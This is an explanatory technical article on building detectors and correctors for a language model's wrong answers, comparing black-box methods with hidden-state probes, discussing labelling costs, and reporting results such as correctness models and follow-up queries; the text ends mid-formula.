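# Adding error detection and correction to a base model: black-box methods and methods that use its internals

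## The job and the kinds of access

A trained AI model makes mistakes, and whoever runs it can add a second component that flags wrong outputs and tries to fix them. This approach applies to any AI model, though most recent work concerns language models.

Google's AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of its search results, show why someone might want such a component. The system gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. The example comes from the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times story. For the story, the startup Oumi checked the answers to 4,326 searches and found about 91% of them accurate. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble what people search for.

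Google had moved to a stronger model between Oumi's two rounds of testing, and accuracy had risen from 85%. Many organisations cannot switch to a stronger model. Suppose a firm runs a question-answering model with a similar record, about nine wrong answers in every hundred, and will not retrain it. In *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning*, Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues (2021) list reasons why a firm might decide against retraining. To preserve a large model's existing skills, its owner needs the full set of training data and a lot of computing power for each repair. Even then, new errors may appear, and nobody knows in advance how likely the retraining is to damage something that worked.

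### Detector and corrector

The model that the firm leaves alone is the base model. Write x for its input (the question) and y for its output (the answer). A detector is a component that scores how likely a given output is to be wrong:

s = g(x, y)

Here s is a number, usually between 0 and 1, and g, which produces it, can be a second language model, a small classifier, or a set of learned rules of the kind that *Metacognitive AI* (Wei, Shakarian and colleagues, 2024) describes. A corrector is a component that changes or replaces an output that the detector has flagged. If s is below a threshold, the user gets y. If s is above it, the corrector takes over and might look the answer up, query a stronger model, or return "I don't know".

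Gorban's group uses "corrector" for the whole add-on, which includes both the error classifier and the new decision. *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants* (Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues, 2018) sets four requirements for an ideal corrector: it should be simple, leave the system's existing skills undamaged, learn fast and without repeated rounds of training, and fix new mistakes without undoing earlier fixes. An external add-on makes part of this easy, because the firm can always remove it to restore the original model.

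The requirement about working skills is harder to meet than it looks. The firm's model gets 91 of every hundred answers right. A detector that wrongly flags one in ten of those will flag about nine right answers, as many as the model gets wrong, and the corrector could then make any of those right answers wrong.

So far the detector sees only what a user sees. It can also take a third input:

s = g(x, y, h)

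where h stands for the base model's hidden states, numbers that the model computes on its way to the answer.

### Inside a language model

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. It then predicts one token at a time. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025) divide into three parts in *Speech and Language Processing*.

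The first part turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The second is a stack of layers, also called blocks, typically 12 to 96 and sometimes more. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same length. In a step called attention, it mixes in information from earlier tokens. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", for example, the vector for "it" draws on the vectors for "chicken" and "road", since the word could refer to either. The vector a model computes for a token at a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation.

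The third part, the language modelling head, takes the last layer's vector and computes a score u for every token in the vocabulary. These raw scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. After "So long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability. The model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36. Software usually reports the logarithm of each probability, or logprob, because sums of logarithms are easier to handle than products of many small numbers.

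For error detection, these signals differ in how much detail they provide. If the firm's model has written "198" in its answer about the museum and now gives "7" a probability of 0.55 and "6" a probability of 0.40, the text will show only "1987", but the probabilities also show that "1986" was a close alternative. A model can also give a wrong token a probability of 0.99, and then the probabilities do not help. The hidden states contain far more numbers. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers computes 131,072 of them for every token, and these may contain information about whether the answer is right.

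The usual tool for finding such a trace is a probe, a small classifier trained on hidden states. Often it is a logistic regression:

s = σ(w·h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The detector multiplies each number in h by a learned weight, adds the results and a learned constant b, and maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. With a single hidden state of 4,096 numbers, it has 4,097 values to learn. Gnosis, a larger detector introduced in Ghasemabadi and Niu's *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (2025), has about 5 million parameters. It reads the last layer's hidden states for the whole question and answer, along with the attention weights, which record how much each token drew on the others. The base model stays frozen.

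### Who can see what

Black-box access shows only the base model's inputs and output text. Output-probability access, often called grey-box, adds the model's next-token probabilities. Internal access, often called white-box, adds the hidden states, which a method can read and sometimes change. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detectors, sorts methods into the same three groups.

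What a detector can use in practice depends on where the base model runs.

| Signal | Commercial interface | Self-hosted open-weight model | The model's developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output text | yes | yes | yes |
| Next-token probabilities | some models, some settings | yes | yes |
| Hidden states | no | yes | yes |
| Training data and earlier versions | no | seldom | yes |

A firm that rents a model through a commercial interface (an API) can count on the text and little else. Even the text may be incomplete: Anthropic's compatibility layer for software written for OpenAI's interface leaves out the model's written reasoning, though the company's own interface can return a summary. As for hidden states, Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities*, note that frontier models do not provide them. ("Hallucination"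 is the field's word for fluent output that is false.)

Token probabilities used to be easier to get. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a now-archived recipe, showed developers how to request the log probability (logprob) of every output token and of up to five likely tokens at each position. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) still describes such signals as commonly available from commercial interfaces, but for the newest models that is mostly out of date. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run with reasoning switched off, though three smaller or older models in the family can. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers only the compatibility layer, lists logprobs as "Ignored" in requests and "Always empty" in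 responses. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* why logprobs had stopped working, and a reply confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them. They still worked for that user on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A firm has much more access when it downloads an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, and runs it on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* shows that the Transformers library returns the logits with the model's result, and also returns the hidden states if the developer turns on one option. According to documentation quoted in a forum thread, *Hidden states embedding tensors*, the hidden states include one set of vectors from the initial encoding and one from each layer, with a vector for every token. Faster software built for serving many users has its own settings.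 For vLLM, a widely used example, *How to obtain the logprob of a specified token in a step?* explains how to get the top logprobs for the tokens of both the answer and the prompt.

The model's developer has all of this, plus the model's history. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which is about investigating incidents, counts the saved versions from training, the training configuration and the training data as white-box materials. The developer also knows when the next update is due, which matters if a detector depends on the current version's hidden states.

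### The same words for different access

Authors draw the lines between these levels in different places. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) and *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) use only two categories and put token probabilities in the white-box one, with hidden states. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) uses the logprobs of the most likely tokens at each step, perhaps 15 of them, but calls its setting black-box on the grounds that an outside customer could get those logprobs.

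The meaning of "grey-box" also varies. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which deals with outside safety testers, uses the term to include limited access to hidden activations. *AI Forensics* uses it to mean the logs, prompts and tool records that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model.

The 2025 "black-box" method cannot run on GPT-6 Astra, because the model's interface does not return the numbers the method needs. A paper reporting that white-box methods beat black-box ones may have shown only that token probabilities beat plain text, which leaves open whether hidden states add anything. It is therefore worth checking which signals the detector read in any such paper.

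### Measuring a detector

For example, a detector might give five answers scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, where a high score means "probably wrong". The first and third answers are wrong, and the other three are right.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a detector ranks answers. It is the chance that the detector ranks a random correct answer as safer than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores above all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 scores above two of them but below the right answer at 0.6. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers score correctness and others score error, but the AUROC is the same as long as the scores and labels use the same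 direction.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Say that a detector gives an error probability of 0.2 to each of 100 answers, and 35 of them turn out to be wrong. The gap is 0.15. It gives 0.7 to another 100 answers, of which 75 are wrong, a gap of 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of such gaps, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |observed error rate − mean stated probability|

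For these 200 answers it is 0.10.

A detector can have a good AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse. Halving every score of a well-calibrated detector makes its probabilities wrong but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking stays the same. A detector that gives every answer from the firm's model a score of 0.09, the model's overall error rate, is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so it can't help decide which answers to hold back.

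Coverage and risk describe that decision. Coverage is the share of answers that the system delivers, and risk is the error rate among the delivered answers. If the firm delivers all five answers from the first example, coverage is 100% and risk is 40%. Withholding the answer at 0.9 lowers coverage to 80% and risk to 25%. Also withholding the one at 0.6 lowers coverage to 60% but raises risk to 33%, because that answer was right. Delivering only the last two answers gives 40% coverage and zero risk. A better ranking lets the firm reach a given risk while withholding fewer answers. How many to withhold is a business decision that a medical service and a trivia app will make differently.

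### Three costs

The choice between a black-box detector and one that reads the model's internals depends on how accurate each is relative to what it requires. There are three kinds of requirements.

Most detectors learn from examples of the base model's answers that a person or an automated process has labelled right or wrong. The approaches differ in how many labelled examples they need and in whether labels from one model can be used for another.

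Engineering work includes building the detector and running it alongside the base model for every request. A black-box detector can work with any interface to the model, but a probe needs serving software that exposes hidden states, so the firm must usually host the base model itself.

Finally, a detector may lose accuracy on new data or a new base model. Gorban and colleagues warn in their 2021 paper that real-world data is not a random sample from one fixed source. A detector trained on trivia questions may be used on legal ones, a mismatch called distribution shift. If the base model is updated, a probe's weights may not fit the new model's hidden states. A black-box detector can still take the new model's text as input, but it learned from patterns in the old model's output.

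## Collecting labelled errors and what they cost

Before a firm can train a detector, it needs a record of what its base model got right and wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, describe how to build one. They start from questions with reference answers, such as "What is the capital of Connecticut?" and "Hartford". They run the base model on every question and let it answer freely, as it would for a user. Then they compare each answer with the reference and give it a label z, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each row of the finished dataset holds a question, the model's answer and the label:

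(x, y, z)

If the firm plans to train a probe, it also saves the hidden states h, so each row becomes (x, y, h, z). Apart from h, the two approaches collect the same data.

The firm has to keep some rows out of training so it can test the detector on them. If it samples several answers to a question, they should all go on the same side of the split. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) sampled ten programs for each programming problem. They split the data by problem, with 60% of the problems for training, 20% for choosing settings and 20% for testing. If they had split it by program, a detector could have scored well by remembering which problems the model tends to fail.

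### Graders and their mistakes

A grader can look at the reference answer, which a detector won't have when a real user asks a question. That makes grading much easier than detection, but graders still make mistakes.

The simplest grader searches the model's output for the reference answer. Orgad's group counts an output as correct if the reference answer appears in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and found it accurate in almost all cases. On one dataset it marked too many right answers wrong, so they used a language model as the grader there.

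Matching answers against a reference fails when a right answer takes an unexpected form. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that its stored labels mark "true" as wrong when the reference is "yes", and mark right answers to true-or-false questions as wrong when the reference is a letter code. They also count every answer the grader could not parse as an error. The paper's probes were trained on these labels, so they partly learned to detect formatting.

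A looser kind of matching counts shared words. ROUGE-L, a common measure, scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, and the grader accepts answers that score above a threshold. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compared ROUGE-L with human labels on 900 answers. Even with thresholds tuned on those same answers, ROUGE-L missed 197 errors and flagged 48 right answers, so about 27% of its labels were wrong. *CHORD* (2026) explains that word matching can miss errors because a fluent wrong answer can look very similar to the reference. For example, "The museum opened in 1987" shares four of its five words with "The museum opened in 1986".

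For code, the grader can run the program against a set of tests. Campos and colleagues graded their programs this way, but they acknowledge that tests can miss errors. A faulty program that passes every test gets the label "correct".

A judge model is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is right. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) used one because its base models wrote whole paragraphs, with an average of 198 tokens for one set of questions. A judge can accept "true" when the reference is "yes", but its labels depend on how the prompt defines an error. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, GPT-5.4 flagged many right answers as wrong when the prompt asked about faithfulness, which is whether a source supports the answer. A different prompt removed many of those false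 alarms. The choice of prompt mattered less for Claude Opus 4.7.

Human labellers make mistakes too. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), a GPT model and a Gemini model agreed with each other and disagreed with the human label on about 9% of examples. Human adjudicators then rechecked every example where at least one model disagreed with the label. With their new labels, both models' measured accuracy went up. Some of that rise comes from the procedure, since nobody rechecked the examples where both models agreed with the original label.

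The firm also has to decide how to treat refusals such as "I don't know". Orgad's group drops them from the dataset. The judge in *CHORD* first puts them in a separate category and then merges them with the correct answers, because that detector looks for false claims. If the firm's corrector looks up missing answers, the firm might want to count refusals as errors instead. Two detectors can therefore have different AUROCs on the same questions because their builders treated refusals differently.

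Some projects accept rougher labels so they can collect more of them. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) combines three automatic signals into a label and stores it with the full hidden states. Only the dataset builder computes these signals, so they add no computation when the detector runs.

### How many labels a detector needs

Raw confidence needs no labels for training. Campos and colleagues ask the base model whether its program is correct and use the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the score. A firm would still need some labelled answers to measure how good that score is and to set the threshold.

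They used 512 correct programs and 512 wrong ones for their probe. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *PARALLAX* that 250 labelled answers were enough for two kinds of probe to come close to their best performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, though that best was an AUROC of only about 0.75. Orgad's group used up to 10,000 training examples per dataset.

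Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 graded answers per dataset to train correctness models, which are language models fine-tuned to predict whether an answer is right. They also trained one correctness model on about 80,000 answers pooled from eight base models. The researchers used the data they had available, so the difference between 1,024 and 10,000 does not measure how much more data a correctness model needs.

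Adjusting an existing detector can take far fewer labelled examples. Xiao's group trained a correctness model on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and tested it on TriviaQA. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA dataset, around 700 graded answers, reduced its calibration error (ECE) there from 0.105 to 0.031. The AUROC stayed at 0.896 because the ranking of answers barely changed.

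### When errors are rare

The counts above hide a cost. A firm can't order 512 wrong answers. It has to grade answers until it has found them, and if the base model errs at rate e, finding k errors takes on average

N = k / e

graded answers. At an error rate of 5%, 512 wrong answers require 512 / 0.05 = 10,240 graded ones.

| Base model's error rate | Graded answers needed to find 512 errors |
|---|---|
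| 20% | 2,560 |
| 9% | 5,689 |
| 5% | 10,240 |
| 1% | 51,200 |

At one minute per answer, a person would need about 170 hours to label the answers for the 5% row and more than 850 hours for the 1% row. Campos's group had an easier time because neither passing nor failing programs were rare. Between 24% and 80% of their models' programs passed the tests, depending on the model and the benchmark.

The same arithmetic applies to black-box detectors. Gemma3-27B, one of the base models that Xiao's group studied, answered 78.8% of MMLU questions correctly, so 10,000 of its graded answers contain about 2,100 errors. If a base model errs 5% of the time, 10,000 graded answers contain only 500 errors, and a firm would have to grade about 42,000 to train its correctness model on 2,100 errors. The firm could train on all 42,000 answers, but most would be correct and provide little information about what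 errors look like.

Collecting the same number of errors requires grading more answers as base models improve. When the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews rose from 85% to 91%, the number of answers someone would have to grade to find 512 errors rose from about 3,400 to about 5,700.

The grader's mistakes also do more damage when errors are rare. Suppose a grader catches every wrong answer but also marks 2% of right answers as wrong. Among 10,240 answers from the 5% model, it finds the 512 real errors and adds about 195 false ones, so more than a quarter of the answers it marks wrong are correct. For a base model that is wrong half the time, the same grader would add only about ten false errors to 512 real ones. People can remove the false errors by rechecking only the 707 answers marked wrong, but this can't recover real errors if the grader misses some.

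The firm can collect errors faster in several ways. It can sample several answers to each question, as Campos's group did, but a detector learns less from ten wrong answers to one question than from wrong answers to ten questions. It can pick harder questions, but then the dataset looks less like what users ask. Or it can have another model write deliberately wrong answers, which gives it as many errors as it wants. Some widely used research datasets contain errors made this way, and these errors have caused a serious problem.

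### Datasets that give the answer away

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, using Llama-3.3-70B as the base model, and ran a few of them on eleven more models. They also included a control that measures how similar a wrong answer is to the reference answer using TF-IDF, which represents each text by its words and gives rare words more weight. The control uses no model internals.

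On HaluEval, a popular dataset of questions with right and wrong answers, this control reached an AUROC of 0.98. It scored 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. Only the HaluEval result fits the abstract's description of near-perfect scores. The printed formula gives one score per pair of answers, so it is unclear how the control ranks the two answers within a pair.

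The flaw is in how people built these datasets. For HaluEval, ChatGPT generated the answer pairs, and the test prompt shows the base model both the correct answer and the false one. The base model writes neither, a set-up called teacher forcing. A detector can then succeed by learning how made-up answers differ in wording from reference answers, without learning when the base model itself makes mistakes. Detectors that use hidden states have the same problem, because hidden states encode the wording of the text the model has just read.

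Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in its original format, but only 0.62 when the base model wrote its own answers to the questions. Some of that drop may be because the base model's mistakes are harder to spot than the ones ChatGPT invented, but 0.62 is the better guide to how the probe would do in use.

On HaluBench, which the paper classifies as a dataset of freely written answers, DRIFT and an older probe called SAPLMA both reached 0.91. The paper gives two values for the text control, 0.77 in the main results table and about 0.50 in a diagram, so the probes' lead over plain text is either 0.14 or about 0.41. On RAGTruth, where people labelled answers that a model had written from retrieved documents, both probes scored just under 0.5, no better than guessing.

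A firm can run the same kind of check on its own data by training a simple classifier on the text alone and comparing its score with the detector's. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat a method as suspect if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text-only classifier's. By that rule DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is suspect, although their results table doesn't mark it. Scores that close mean that the dataset can't be used to distinguish the detector from the classifier, but they don't prove that the detector relies on wording, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

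An even cruder classifier can show which feature of the text is responsible. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) uses a logistic regression on 27 surface features, such as sentence length and the rates of punctuation and capital letters, for the related task of detecting AI-written text. Without seeing any words, the classifier reached F1 scores (a measure of classification accuracy, at most 1) between 0.833 and 0.997. Testing each feature separately then identified the differences. Some came from formatting and disappeared after cleaning, but in two datasets the difference was in average word length, which cleaning cannot remove.

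Answer length should be tested separately as an error detector. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, both in HaluEval and in answers that models wrote themselves, and that length alone often matches more sophisticated detectors. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a rule based on length beat two probes in all 20 runs. If the base model's wrong answers do tend to be longer, length is a legitimate clue and the firm should use it, but measuring it requires no access to hidden states.

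The firm can check whether a detector adds anything beyond length by comparing answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) sorted its test answers into four groups by length, and its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group, so length cannot explain much of its performance. The AUROC was 0.865 among the longest tenth of answers, but that group had only 31 answers.

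### What to store, and what to reuse

Text takes up almost no space: 10,240 answers of 198 tokens each come to about 10 megabytes. Hidden states can take up a great deal. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model, the 131,072 numbers for each token take up 262 kilobytes at two bytes each. The storage for those 10,240 answers then depends on how much the firm keeps:

| What the firm saves for each answer | Total for 10,240 answers |
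|---|---|
| One layer, one token | 84 megabytes |
| All layers, one token | 2.7 gigabytes |
| All layers, all 198 tokens | 530 gigabytes |

Averaging the hidden states over tokens is a common compromise. Hussain and Kantarcioglu saved one averaged vector per layer at four bytes per number, and their files for the 70-billion-parameter model took up about 28 gigabytes for some 4,100 examples. Alternatively, the firm can save only the text and run it through the model again when it needs the hidden states, as long as it keeps that exact version of the model.

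When the base model changes, the questions, reference answers, tests and grading software remain useful. The labels don't carry over automatically because, as Orgad and colleagues note, an error dataset is specific to the model that wrote the answers. The old model's "1987" is still wrong, but the new model may answer "1986". The firm has to run the new model on all the questions and grade its answers. The old label still holds wherever both models give the same answer, which saves some work if people do the grading.

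Stored hidden states are tied even more closely to one model. A different model may use vectors of another length, and even an updated version can represent the same text with different numbers. The firm therefore has to collect the hidden states again, unless it can repair the old probe without new labels, which is sometimes possible after an update.

Labels collected for earlier base models can still be useful for a black-box detector. Xiao and colleagues trained a correctness model on answers from eight base models, which did not include Phi-3-mini. It predicted whether Phi-3-mini's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a correctness model trained on Phi-3-mini's own graded answers. For Qwen3-32B, which was also new to the pooled model, the two approaches scored almost the same, at 0.877 and 0.876. A firm with graded answers from several earlier base models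 may therefore have a working detector as soon as it switches to a new one, though it would still need some fresh labels to confirm that the detector works.

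## Building a detector outside the base model

Once a firm has questions, answers and grades, it can use any of four methods to build a detector without reading the base model's hidden states.

| Method | What the detector reads | What the firm trains | Access to the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness model | the question and the answer | a second language model | text |
| Follow-up questions | the base model's "yes" probabilities for about 50 extra questions | a linear classifier | token probabilities, or text with many more queries |
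| Agreement among samples | several answers to the same question | nothing, apart from a threshold | text |
| Error rules | the output and a list of true-or-false conditions | a choice of conditions | text |

### Correctness models

Xiao and colleagues built their correctness models from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Each training prompt contains the base model's name, the question and the base model's full response, followed by a request for a one-word verdict, "yes" or "no". The correct verdict comes from the grade in the dataset. The model is trained only to predict this verdict, so it gets no training in writing answers.

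They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. The model went through about 10,000 graded answers once. In use it writes nothing. The detector reads off the probability of "yes" as the next token:

P(correct | x, y) = P("yes" | base model's name, x, y)

The error score s is 1 minus the probability that the Qwen model gives to "yes". If that probability is 0.3 after the model reads that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, s is 0.7. Scoring each answer took about an eighth of a second. The firm needs full control of the Qwen model, which it can download, but needs only text from the base model.

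Batch size, the number of examples the model is trained on between updates, can affect calibration much more than accuracy. With a batch size of 1, a correctness model for Qwen2.5-7B judged 81.0% of answers correctly, but its calibration error (ECE) was 0.146. With a batch size of 16, it judged 79.2% correctly and its ECE was only 0.025. A firm that picks settings by accuracy alone could end up with probabilities too poorly calibrated to use.

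The group trained one correctness model for each of eight base models, and then a single one on the pooled answers of all eight. These are the results on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exam questions, for two of the base models:

| Detector | Gemma3-27B: AUROC | Gemma3-27B: ECE | Llama3.1-8B: AUROC | Llama3.1-8B: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True): the same yes-or-no prompt, no training | 0.707 | 0.197 | 0.807 | 0.219 |
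| Qwen3-32B states a percentage | 0.725 | 0.166 | 0.833 | 0.161 |
| The same, with five similar graded answers in the prompt | 0.796 | 0.119 | 0.862 | 0.103 |
| Correctness model for one base model | 0.811 | 0.037 | 0.857 | 0.017 |
| Correctness model pooled over eight | 0.865 | 0.029 | 0.890 | 0.023 |

Training improved calibration most. The untrained methods were off by 10 to 22 percentage points on average, and the trained ones by 2 to 4. The gain in ranking was less consistent. Without any training, a larger model with five graded examples in its prompt ranked Llama3.1-8B's answers slightly better than the single-target correctness model did. But it took about 2.6 seconds per answer, roughly twenty times as long as the correctness model.

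The single-target model looks weaker when measured by accuracy. Gemma3-27B gets 78.8% of these questions right, so a detector that labels every answer correct is 78.8% accurate. The single-target model was 79.6% accurate and the pooled one 83.6%.

Pooling raised the AUROC for all eight base models on both MMLU and TriviaQA. The average rose from 0.825 to 0.866 on MMLU and from 0.869 to 0.901 on TriviaQA. On Spider, where the base model turns a question into a database query, pooling over six models raised the AUROC for Llama3.1-8B from 0.901 to 0.929.

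Some of this gain probably comes from the amount of training, since the pooled model was trained on eight answers per question, compared with one for each single-target model. When Xiao's group trained both kinds until they stopped improving, the single-target model's score for Llama3.1-8B rose from 0.857 to 0.894, about as much as pooling had added. The pooled model's score also rose, to 0.912. A firm with only one base model can therefore get much of the benefit by training longer on the answers it has.

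If the firm tolerates errors in 5% of delivered answers, the pooled model gives Llama3-70B 30.0% more coverage than the base model's own token-based confidence and 10.8% more than a single-target correctness model.

#### What the correctness model learns from

To find out which part of the input matters, the group removed the response in stages. These are the AUROCs for Llama3.1-8B:

| The detector sees | One base model | Pooled over eight |
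|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the letter of the chosen answer | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone is quite informative, because some questions are hard for most models. A detector that sees only the question can run before the base model answers and send hard questions elsewhere. The base model's chosen letter adds about 0.07, since Qwen3-8B can often answer the question correctly itself and compare its answer with that letter.

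The full response adds another 0.04 to 0.05. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to phrasing, such as the difference between "I believe the answer is 4" and a plain "4". That explanation is probably too narrow, because responses to maths questions often contain more than 1,000 tokens of working, which a detector can check for mistakes as well as for signs of doubt.

#### Reward models and verifiers

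Reward models also score answers, and developers use the scores to train language models. Most reward models learn from people's choices between two answers, but some, often called verifiers, learn from answers labeled right or wrong. An outcome reward model scores a finished solution, and a process reward model scores each step.

The main difference is that these models do not receive the name of the model that wrote the answer. Their developers leave it out deliberately, because an answer should not get a higher reward just for coming from a strong model. A correctness model does receive the name and trains on the base model's actual record, so it can learn that a certain model is good at history and bad at law. This helps most on questions that the detector can't answer itself, where a verifier has little evidence for judging the answer. The scores differ as well, since many reward models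 output a number with no fixed range, which the firm would have to convert into a probability.

The name mattered only a little on MMLU. When the group removed it from the pooled model that takes the question and answer letter as input, the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.847. Accuracy fell more, from 78.9% to 76.3%. Most of the pooled model's skill therefore comes from knowledge of the subject, which a good verifier also has.

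#### What the comparison leaves out

Xiao and colleagues discuss hidden-state probes only as related work and did not include one among their baselines. Their results show that a trained detector beats an untrained one, but not whether a firm with access to the model's internals should train a correctness model or a probe. They also found that a model is no better at judging its own answers than an unrelated model is, but that is a separate question from what a probe could read from the model's hidden states.

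A correctness model is weakest when it can't answer the question itself and its training data contained nothing similar. If Qwen3-8B can't produce the museum's opening date, it can only base its estimate on how often the base model gets dates like this wrong. A correctness model also needs recalibrating on a new kind of question.

### Follow-up questions

A detector can also get information by asking the base model more questions. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, call their version QueRE. After the base model has answered, QueRE puts about 50 yes-or-no questions to it, each one separately, and records how likely the model is to reply "yes". For follow-up question qⱼ the recorded value is

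zⱼ = P("yes" | x, y, qⱼ)

with the probabilities of "yes" and "no" scaled to add up to 1. A logistic regression then combines the values:

P(correct) = σ(β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + β_d z_d + b)

The classifier learns the weights β and the constant b from graded answers. QueRE adds as inputs the model's confidence before it sees its own answer and, for multiple-choice tasks, the probability of each option. Even with these inputs, the classifier learns only dozens of weights, compared with thousands for a typical probe.

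The researchers wrote a few of the questions themselves, such as "Are you sure?" and "Would you change your answer?", and had a GPT-4 model generate 40 more. Many of the generated questions, such as "Are you capable of generating poetry?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?", have nothing to do with the answer. The method only needs the probability of "yes" to correlate with whether the answer is right, so the replies don't have to be truthful. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences still gave the classifier some useful signal, although real follow-up questions generally did better. Asking GPT-4 for a more varied set of questions did not reliably help.

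In its normal form, the method is grey-box because it needs token probabilities, though Sam and colleagues call it black-box. It also makes extra queries to the base model, so it can't score old logged answers from a model that is no longer available.

#### Results on maths and code

The researchers tested QueRE on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CodeContests, a set of programming problems, with GPT-4o judging which answers were right. These are the AUROCs:

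| Task | Base model | QueRE | Best other method in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5 | 0.775 | 0.750 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini | 0.732 | 0.555 |
| CodeContests | GPT-3.5 | 0.680 | 0.600 |
| CodeContests | GPT-4o-mini | 0.792 | 0.560 |

Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, came second in every row except the third, where the model's top token probabilities came second. QueRE's lead is large for GPT-4o-mini and small for GPT-3.5 on maths. The comparison includes no probes because OpenAI does not release the hidden states of either model.

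#### How strong was the probe it beat?

With the open-weight LLaMA3 models the researchers could run a probe as well. It was a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last token. For LLaMA3-70B the AUROCs were:

| Task | QueRE | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| SQuAD (open-ended) | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| BoolQ (yes or no) | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| CommonsenseQA (multiple choice) | 0.96 | 0.95 |
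| HaluEval (closed-ended) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| WinoGrande (two options) | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DHate (hate speech) | 0.79 | 1.00 |

Across three sizes of LLaMA3, QueRE beat the white-box probe in all six comparisons on open-ended questions, but the probe won nine of the fifteen comparisons on other tasks. The claim that QueRE "often beats a white-box method" is therefore accurate, but QueRE's wins are concentrated in two datasets.

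The probe was also fairly weak. The paper reports no search for the best layer, and layers can differ a lot. The classifier used the default settings of a standard software library. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it had 1,000 training examples and a vector of 8,192 numbers as input, so it had to learn about eight weights per example. QueRE has far fewer weights, so a shortage of data hurts it much less. The comparison is fair for a firm with 1,000 labels and no time to tune a probe, but it gives little evidence of what a well-built probe could do.

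On the open-ended tasks, QueRE scored between 0.89 and 0.96 for the LLaMA models but only 0.68 to 0.71 for the GPT models, where simpler methods sometimes beat it. Grading may explain part of this difference, because SQuAD answers had to match the reference exactly and the detector may partly have learned to predict formatting. Much of the LLaMA result also came from a single question. For the 3-billion-parameter model on SQuAD, "Do you think your answer is correct?" scored 0.92 by itself, compared with 0.96 for the full method.

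#### When the interface hides the probabilities

Without token probabilities, the firm can ask each follow-up question k times and use the share of "yes" replies as an estimate of zⱼ. If the true probability is 0.7 and k is 10, the estimate will typically be off by about 0.14. The Sam group's analysis puts the error in the classifier's weights at the order of

1/√n + √n/k

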